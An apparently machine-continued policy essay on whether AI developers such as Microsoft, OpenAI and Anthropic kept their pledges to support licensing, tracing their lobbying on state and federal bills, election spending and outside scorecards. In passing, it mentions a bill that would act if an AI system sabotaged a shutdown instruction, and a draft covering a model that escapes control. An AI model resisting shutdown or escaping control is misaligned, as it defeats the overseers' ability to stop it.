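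The Commission can hold talks with a developer before demanding changes to its model. If the developer offers commitments to deal with a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding. A promise to fix a named weakness by a set date could become enforceable this way, but a pledge as vague as Microsoft's third would be poorly suited to this.

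## What companies did when real bills appeared

A company can easily support regulation that nobody has drafted. Once a bill specifies a threshold, an authority and a penalty, the company has to decide which parts it can accept. Most AI bills since 2023 have not included licensing, so companies have seldom had to support or oppose it. But a company that resists a duty to publish its safety tests would hardly welcome a duty to ask permission, so its response to a weaker bill is still some evidence of how it would respond to licensing.

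### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

In June 2023, five weeks after Altman asked senators for licences, Time magazine reported on documents obtained from the European Commission about OpenAI's lobbying. European lawmakers had considered treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", which would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. OpenAI argued in a paper it sent to officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had also wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that chose such uses. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped the broad classification and gave the makers of large models a shorter list of duties.

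OpenAI's two positions are compatible, though the timing looks bad. Altman wanted licences only above a high threshold of capability, and GPT-3 would have fallen well below it. His threat in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act is harder to defend. He withdrew it within days. When the EU published its voluntary code of practice in 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic signed it and Meta refused.

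### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Senator Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, managing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by AI could sue.

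Brad Smith testified on the outline a few days later, welcoming it as a positive step and supporting licences for advanced models in high-risk uses. His testimony is the best evidence that Microsoft meant what it had promised in May, because the plan came from two senators who had the power to introduce it.

However, the outline was about as general as Microsoft's own pledge. It had no numerical threshold and no pass-or-fail test for applicants. Microsoft had offered to help governments work out such details, but the outline never became law.

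### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was a harder test of companies' intentions. It would have required developers of very large models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor, though not to get a licence. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed the attorney general to sue violators.

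OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, telling Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier safety. Google and Meta also objected. Two former OpenAI employees replied publicly that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it when there was an actual bill.

Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill in July. Legislators made several of them, dropping a proposed state body for frontier models and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September.

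Anthropic therefore acted as if it objected to particular clauses, naming them and viewing the bill more favorably once they changed. But those clauses included the new public body and much of the power to act early, the parts of the bill that most resembled a licensing regime.

OpenAI's objection can be checked against later events. If the problem was that a state had written the rules, OpenAI should have supported similar rules from Congress.

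California's next attempt, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic later supported a transparency law in Illinois, and OpenAI had also backed state laws by the time it took a position on a federal bill in 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Leading developers have supported laws that require them to publish documents much more readily than laws that would let an official stop a model.

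### Altman's change of position

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had proposed a licensing agency. This time he called requiring government approval before release "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and asked for light federal rules.

He did not say at the hearing that he would still accept licences for a few very capable models, though he could have meant only that a broad system of approvals would be harmful. OpenAI's plan of June 2026 also ruled out a government veto for the most capable models, the group he had wanted licensed in 2023.

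In the meantime, President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese developer could come close to the American leaders, and OpenAI had become a much larger business. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers.

By 30 November 2026, Altman had partly returned to his earlier position. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Like Amodei's thresholds, this would amount to a licence only if laboratories needed a public authority to accept their proof.

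### The push to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Amodei opposed it publicly. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

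A company can want one national law instead of fifty state laws and still want that law to be strict. The moratorium fits this defence poorly because it would have removed the state laws even if Congress never passed a national one.

Republican lawmakers circulated new preemption language that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), but failed to get it into that year's defence bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut some broadband funding for states with laws deemed "onerous". A June 2026 House draft included a shorter, three-year preemption of state laws, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that technology companies would use such a clause to challenge state measures in court.

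Some companies and trade groups also fought state laws one at a time. xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, as did the Justice Department. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had supported SB 1047 in 2024. The Colorado law mainly concerned discrimination, so he may have objected to its subject rather than to regulation in general.

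In May 2026, CCIA, the trade association that had doubted Commerce's customer checks, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued in December that differing state rules burden small businesses most and that the real aim was a "harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

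Anthropic's record on this subject is also mixed. Its draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The company opposed weak federal preemption in June, so the draft is consistent with that position only if it is itself a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the main House bill, according to The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

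### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced that House bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and gives larger developers heavier duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments among those heavier duties.

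Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license verifiers, the organisations that check developers, and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved poor, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model. Developers would not need permission to train or release anything. However, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom thought this power came too late and wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

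OpenAI supported the requirement for outside audits, but not the whole bill. This partly supports what it said about SB 1047, because this bill was federal and OpenAI accepted one of its main duties. It also fits the company's June plan, which accepted outside scrutiny but rejected a government veto.

After the November 2026 midterms gave Democrats control of both houses from January, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her outline of 19 November would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who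 had not agreed to the changes.

The rewrite would give companies the national standard they have asked for but leave California free to go further. Their responses will show which of them want federal safety rules and which mainly want to get rid of state ones.

### Bills that would let the government stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, appeared on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to its sponsors' announcement, developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. The Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order if, for example, a system sabotaged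 a shutdown instruction, or if unintended AI conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, and officials might begin by making the company restrict access or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment when the bill appeared, according to TRT Haber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ABD'yi karıştırdı*, although Jack Clark of Anthropic had complained that the AI industry had an accelerator and no brake. In its October letter to Newsom, Anthropic opposed any requirement to build switches that shut down whole models. It said disabling a single misbehaving agent or cutting off one customer would be more effective.

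The House bill already allows for narrow measures of that kind, so the disagreement is about whether a company must also keep a way to turn everything off. Anthropic can't object that a complete shutdown is impossible, at least for models that customers reach through its servers, because it turned off two models for all its customers within hours of the government's order in June.

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes. The commerce secretary could ask for proof and send government auditors to test products (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court,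 and to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks (CNA, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

Anthropic supports a power to block, but in its letter and draft bill the government would have to persuade a judge before acting, whereas the Senate proposal, as Reuters described it, would let the government act first and the company sue afterward. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that, under the draft, the danger would have to be imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control, and threaten either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could go to court, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

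Under those terms, the Commerce Department could not have cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter, as it did in June. That experience gave Anthropic good reason to want a fairer process, but the company also has an interest in a process that is hard for the government to use.

Congress left for its pre-election break soon afterwards, and by late October the Senate proposal had not advanced, CNA reported. Trump had already suggested that he would not sign new AI rules.

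Only one of these bills, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar on 23 September, included a true licence for developers. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter, and that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve every advanced model before release. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced development until the department was ready, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. A company could oppose it because of the ban and still sincerely support licensing.

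In early December, the year-end defence bill was the most likely vehicle for AI legislation because Congress has to pass it. The AI provisions under negotiation concern exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei and OpenAI both support three of these proposals, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. The proposed rules are binding, but they would restrict Nvidia and hold back both companies' Chinese rivals, so this support is little evidence of how either company would treat a licence for its own models.

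### Election spending

People in the AI industry have funded election campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees founded in August 2025, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave $50 million together with its founders. Anthropic gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI developers and a few wealthy individuals at more than $180 million before the midterms.

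The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. One of Leading the Future's committees spent $8.3 million against him, while an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him, according to a CNBC count cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Bores lost 39% to 35%.

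CNBC attributed about $34 million in spending across all federal races up to 20 October to Leading the Future's network, and $39 million to groups that wanted stronger safeguards. Published counts differ somewhat, but all include spending by both opponents and supporters of regulation.

Leading the Future also became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, describes AI committees changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Brockman and his wife canceled a planned second gift of $25 million. He said the committee had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according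 to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and a donor doesn't choose every race a network spends on. Even so, in November Brockman asked for much stricter limits on AI than anything in the RAISE Act, months after a network he had funded helped defeat the act's author. Anthropic's spending matched its public statements. Public First, which it backs, also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, the author of SB 1047, in his race for Congress (UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*).

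### Microsoft's own record

Microsoft has endorsed a plan for licensing, but there is no clear public record of it endorsing a licensing bill. In May 2023 Smith compared AI licences to those for cars and said they would encourage responsible conduct without slowing innovation (The Hill's *Microsoft president backs regulatory agency for AI* (2023)). He supported the Blumenthal–Hawley outline that September. By May 2025, when he testified beside Altman, he was concentrating on electricity, skills and exports. Within weeks, Microsoft was reportedly lobbying for the moratorium on state AI laws, although its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised the idea.

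In autumn 2026 Smith moved back towards stricter rules. He backed independent evaluators and told Bloomberg that "at times" the government might need its own off-switch for AI (Bloomberg's *Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators* (2026)). In October he asked for kill switches, compulsory incident reports and evaluation by independent government bodies, according to ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules*. He also wanted governments to decide when independent experts should have to evaluate and approve an AI product before launch, according to Știrile ProTV's *Șeful Microsoft, declarație surprinzătoare despre IA*, citing the BBC. Requiring such approval comes close to requiring a licence. None of these reports connects his requests to a named bill, although the Kill Switch Act already contained one of them.

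The moratorium would not have violated the wording of Microsoft's 2023 pledge, which concerned a national regime. But it fits poorly with the pledge's purpose, because a company that thinks frontier models need a licence should worry about ten years without state rules when no federal rules are in sight. However, Congress has not yet given Microsoft a fair test, which would be a bill with a high threshold, an authority that can refuse a model, and no permanent ban like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

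### Three explanations for the gap

A company that falls short of its pledge may never have meant it. It may want a law but object to a particular bill. Or it may have meant the pledge, but the politics changed and keeping it would have hurt the company or achieved nothing.

The best evidence of insincerity would be private documents, such as a company's instructions to its lobbyists to prevent the licences it publicly asked for. OpenAI's European paper became public through a request for documents, but OpenAI's requests in it did not contradict Altman's testimony. American lobbying filings are less useful because they list the bills a company lobbied on but not whether it supported or opposed them.

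A company that sincerely objects to a bill's text should name the clause, propose better wording, and drop the objection once legislators fix it. Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047 fits this well. OpenAI's conduct fits in part, because it asked for federal rules in 2024 and then supported only some of them in 2026. If OpenAI published its remaining objections to the FRONTIER Act and dropped them as Trahan resolved them, the case that they are sincere would be much stronger. If it replaced them with new objections, insincerity would look more likely.

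If politics explains why companies changed position, several should shift at about the same time, whatever the bills contain, and shift back when the politics do. Altman's path since 2023 appears to fit this pattern, as does Smith's. In one example of the political pressure, the White House told Utah legislators in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on safety plans and incident reports, which then died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). But politics explains companies' silence better than their lobbying, since nobody forced Microsoft or Google to press for the moratorium, if the Financial Times was right that they did.

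Companies that bend to politics are also hard to tell from those that were never sincere, because both stop speaking up for regulation when it is unpopular. The difference is whether the company accepted a disadvantage for its position at the time. Anthropic did when it paid for campaigns against a policy the administration wanted, while already in conflict with that administration. There is less evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft did so in 2025.

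Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A company could therefore endorse a strict bill in 2027 and expect Trump to veto it. Its endorsement would be stronger evidence of support if it also asked him to sign the bill.

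## How outsiders have scored companies' engagement with regulation

Researchers and campaigners have tried to compare what AI companies promise governments with what they do, often by scoring each company. A promise to "support" something is hard to score because the word can mean anything from publishing a friendly press release to providing a year of engineers' time.

A grader has to replace the word with questions that have answers. Microsoft offered to help define the requirements for a licence, so a grader might ask whether it sent any government a draft requirement, whether it did so early enough to matter, and whether officials used it. Outsiders can answer these questions only if Microsoft or the government published the draft. Most graders therefore ask easier questions, such as whether a company has published a policy or which side it took on a bill. They have mainly used four methods:

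| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of public disclosures | Whether a company has published evidence for each part of a promise | Confidential work, and the quality of the published work |
| Expert panel | How specialists judge a company's conduct as a whole | How much each piece of evidence counted |
| Comparison of policy papers | What each company has asked governments to do | Whether the company still wants it, or acts on it |
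| Record of lobbying | Which side a company took on real bills | Positions that it took only in private |

### What a checklist can establish

The White House commitments of July 2023 are easier to score than the licensing pledges because they contain more separate promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, based on the White House's own wording. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by 31 December 2024, so news reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers separately marked all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

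OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The average was 53%. Microsoft came fourth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 22 of 30 points (73%). It earned every point for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and for helping people recognise AI-generated content. It missed the points for outside red-teaming, published safety evaluations and a programme to detect insider threats, among others.

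Microsoft also did not earn the point for sharing information with government, the closest of the 30 to the company's first licensing pledge. Wang and colleagues counted only information that was not already public, and excluded testimony to Congress and sales to federal agencies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, for agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test their models. So 19 months after Microsoft offered governments its "specialized knowledge", the researchers had found no published evidence that it was sharing any privately. Microsoft signed its own agreement with CAISI in May 2026 and would probably earn the point now, which would raise its score to 77% if nothing else had changed.

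Some of the points mean less than they seem to. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many had no models that produced either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child exploitation.

A single company's score can also change an average substantially. The average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the paper's summary but 22.9% in its results section. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which scores zero for this commitment in the summary but gets all three points in the chart of scores.

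The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Members may behave better, but most are also very large companies with more people to write up what they do. An earlier check relied even more on companies' own accounts. According to Wang and colleagues, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories in 2024 how they had met their commitments, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information.

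Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Microsoft's licensing pledges state neither. Wang and colleagues did not score these pledges, because the White House commitments do not mention licences.

### The policies written for the 2023 summit

Researchers have also scored companies against the British government's recommendations for the 2023 summit. Wang and colleagues cite one such review, by hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2023). A reviewer can check whether a company has described a policy in each of the nine areas the government asked about, but these areas concerned the company's own practices and did not include support for licensing. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) endorses licensing under "responsible capability scaling".

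Microsoft is awkward to score because of its partnership with OpenAI. It asked the British government to read its answer together with OpenAI's, because OpenAI had developed the frontier models that Microsoft was selling. Crediting both companies for OpenAI's tests would count the same tests twice, but crediting only OpenAI would ignore Microsoft's part in the joint reviews.

A company can also score differently on its written policy than on its conduct. In October 2023, Microsoft told the British government that it was building the capacity to have independent experts test highly capable models it might train. A reviewer scoring policies could reasonably give credit for that statement, but fourteen months later Wang and colleagues did not find enough evidence to give Microsoft the point for outside red-teaming.

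### How an expert panel treats lobbying

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of adding up points. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the fourth edition, published in July, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts graded nine companies, not including Microsoft. The institute chose companies mainly because they had highly capable models of their own, and it included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

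Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4). OpenAI came second with 2.28, listed as a C in the table and once as a C+ in the text. Google DeepMind got a C with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the information sharing domain. Reviewers grade only the domain as a whole and decide how much each indicator matters. The overall grade is the average of the six domain grades. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, policy engagement would make up one sixtieth of the overall grade. A company that fought every safety bill and fell from an A to an F on policy engagement would then lose only about 0.07 points overall. The gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is 0.27 points.

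The grades fit this estimate. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's engagement was generally positive and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind took a more hostile and at times complicated stance towards safety rules. Both still got a B- for information sharing, compared with Anthropic's B+. The reviewers may have given lobbying more than a tenth of the weight, but it cannot have been the main factor in the grades.

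The Future of Life Institute's indicator of companies' engagement with regulation has changed with each of the last three editions. The summer 2025 version, *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), recorded seven companies' positions on the EU AI Act, American state bills and federal preemption. The winter edition covered eight companies, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). That edition's indicator, renamed *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), added California's SB 53 and noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba had helped to draft Chinese national standards. The 2026 edition added Mistral, an Illinois safety bill and donations to political groups.

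The new name is broader, since a company can engage with policy by helping as well as by resisting. Drafting a national standard is close to what Microsoft offered in its second pledge. However, the institute's evidence shows only that the Chinese companies took part, not what they asked for. The standard that DeepSeek worked on also does not mention frontier risks.

The institute mentions licensing only in passing. It lists Altman's call for licensing in 2023 and his reversal in 2025 under leaders' public statements on extreme risks, so they could affect OpenAI's grade for information sharing even if no one graded the company on licensing. In its evidence on Meta, the institute misleadingly states that the company objected to SB 1047's licensing requirements, although the bill did not require a licence.

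The institute takes political positions of its own, and its grade partly measures whether companies agree with them. One of the ten indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company that thinks a ban would be a mistake can lose marks for not endorsing the statement. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. One of the seven reviewers leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

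Comparing editions of the index reveals when a company has gone back on its word, which a single score would not show. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Because the index does not cover Microsoft, nobody has checked its licensing pledges in this way.

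### When two records disagree

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, records companies' positions on particular laws. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025) summarizes that record, listing who supported and opposed the main bills, but does not score their positions. The Future of Life Institute dates the project's latest update to 15 September 2025, so the record predates the federal bills of 2026.

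A company's score can depend on who interprets the evidence. In its letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, Anthropic said it was not certain that the bill's benefits outweighed its costs. The institute calls Anthropic's position cautious support, while Stein-Perlman calls it neutral. On a scale from 0 for opposition to 2 for support, Anthropic could score a 1 or a 2 for the same letter.

The two also disagree about OpenAI and SB 53. According to the institute's evidence sheet, OpenAI had no public stance on the bill. Stein-Perlman lists it as an opponent and criticises a letter it wrote, which is apparently the letter to Newsom that the institute listed under preemption. The institute's own reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing the bill, so they either had information that wasn't in the sheet or read the letter as Stein-Perlman did.

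Lobbying by trade associations is also hard to score. The institute cites opposition from CCIA, an association to which Google and Meta belong, as evidence of the two companies' positions on the Illinois bill. Stein-Perlman names Microsoft among the companies represented by Tech:NYC, a New York association that opposed the RAISE Act. Membership is weak evidence of a company's position, since an association can take a position that some members dislike. But if graders ignored membership, a company could leave all its unpopular lobbying to its associations. It would be fairer to record an association's position separately and ask each member whether it agrees.

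Stein-Perlman has "less to say" about Microsoft. He notes its lobbying on the EU AI Act and preemption and says it advocates against regulation, but he does not mention the licensing pledges. His record is therefore more useful for checking claims about OpenAI and Anthropic than for judging Microsoft.

### An old source for Microsoft's current position

The newest of these evaluations is the comparison that Pielemeier and colleagues published on 2 November 2026 for a project called the Multistakeholder Approach to Participation in AI Governance. They compared Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in three areas:

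- Pacing is about whether anyone should be able to slow or stop the development or release of a model.
- Development, deployment and disclosure covers tests, audits, transparency and the reporting of incidents.
- Collective action covers the division of work between states and the federal government, and cooperation between countries.

The researchers describe each company's position without scoring it, which avoids false precision and lets a reader see what each company wants. They call the work an initial compilation and plan to update it.

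Such a comparison depends heavily on which documents are included. For OpenAI, Pielemeier and colleagues list its public policy agenda and an essay by Chris Lehane, but not its June 2026 plan, so their chart leaves out the company's explicit rejection in that plan of a veto for CAISI.

They list one source for Microsoft, the Blueprint of May 2023, though their chart also quotes an undated complaint by Brad Smith about the current patchwork of rules. The proposals they used for Google and Meta date from the summer of 2026. Their chart of how companies "want to be governed" therefore relies on a paper almost three and a half years old to show Microsoft asking for a new body to license models and datacentres.

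This is some evidence that Microsoft has not withdrawn the pledge, though it seems inactive. Researchers looking for Microsoft's position in late 2026 still treated the Blueprint as its main statement, which would be unlikely if the company had clearly replaced it. But this is poor evidence of what Microsoft would support now, because the company now develops its own advanced models and would probably need a licence as a developer. Smith's calls in October 2026 for kill switches and independent evaluation are less detailed than the Blueprint but a better guide to the company's current thinking.

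### Marks for the three pledges

None of the scores described above is a score for the licensing pledges. The marks below are the author's own. They use four criteria, each worth up to two points:

- **Specific.** A pledge gets 1 if it comes with a definite mechanism or list of requirements, and 2 if Microsoft also named a recipient and a date.
- **Public.** A pledge gets 1 if Microsoft published it, and 2 if outsiders can also read detailed advice that Microsoft gave a government on the subject.
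- **Costly to the company.** A pledge gets 1 if keeping it would cost Microsoft something substantial, and 2 if Microsoft has already accepted such a cost.
- **Consistent across governments.** A pledge gets 1 if Microsoft has taken partly consistent positions with different authorities, and 2 if it has made them all the same offer and stood by it.

| | Knowledge for the threshold | Help with the requirements | Support for enforcement |
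|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0: "specialized knowledge" for "governments", with no date | 1: a list of tests and notices, but no date or standard for refusal | 1: datacentre licences and customer checks, but no date |
| Public | 1: a published offer, but no published advice on where to set a licensing threshold | 1: testimony in favour of licences, but no draft requirements | 2: a filing on the Commerce Department's draft customer checks |
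| Costly | 1: useful answers could reveal commercial secrets | 0: helping to write its own rules is mostly an advantage | 1: its datacentres would need licences too |
| Consistent | 1: missing from the July 2023 list, but Microsoft later agreed to tests by both CAISI and UK AISI | 1: support for licensing in Washington and London, but looser wording in the British Blueprint | 1: support for customer checks in principle, then a request to narrow them |
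| Total out of 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Several of these marks are debatable. The testing agreements count in Microsoft's favour under the first pledge, although they concern dangerous capabilities in particular models, not the level at which a licence should become compulsory. Almost all the evidence on enforcement comes from Washington, so the third pledge's mark for consistency is the least certain of the twelve. Someone who thought lobbying for the moratorium on state laws contradicted all three pledges could give each a 0 for consistency, making the totals 2, 2 and 4.

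The third pledge scores highest mainly because Microsoft's comments to the Commerce Department are public. The pledge gets both points for openness about advice, even though Microsoft advised weakening a draft enforcement rule. Its total of 5 therefore does not show that Microsoft has helped more with enforcement than with thresholds.

Microsoft's promise of an annual transparency report would get full marks for being specific, because it has a definite product, a regular deadline and a public audience. It would also get full marks for consistency, because Microsoft repeated it to the British government in October 2023. It would probably get nothing for cost. Microsoft could have made a licensing pledge just as specific, for example by promising to send Congress a draft set of licence requirements by the end of 2023 and to publish it.

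### Private advice

All these evaluations depend mostly on published evidence, which is a greater problem for the licensing pledges than for most promises. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report it promised, but much of its work advising officials may happen in private, sometimes for good reasons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not have the authority to reveal what it has told a government.

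Missing evidence can make a company look less helpful or less obstructive than it was. If Microsoft's engineers had spent six months in 2024 helping officials choose tests for biological weapons risks, and the government had kept the work secret, Microsoft would have kept its promise but received no credit. Its score also would not have changed if its lobbyists had privately asked the same officials for a threshold ten times higher, so that fewer of its models would need a licence.

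Stein-Perlman thinks companies are more opposed to regulation in private than in public. He presents this as an impression, and a grader would need documents to score companies on it. Time obtained one such document, an OpenAI paper, from the European Commission, but a grader who relies on occasional disclosures will know most about the companies whose papers happen to become public.

Scores also give companies a reason to publish more without changing what they do. Wang and colleagues point out that companies control their own scores by deciding what to disclose. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its voluntary commitments to the actions it has taken, but add that the page does not show the actions were sufficient. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

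Even when the advice has to stay secret, CAISI could list the companies that gave it and say whether the agency used it. Graders could then credit companies for help that officials actually received. The list would also need some outside checking, because CAISI tests models by agreement with the companies that supply them and so has a reason to speak well of those companies.
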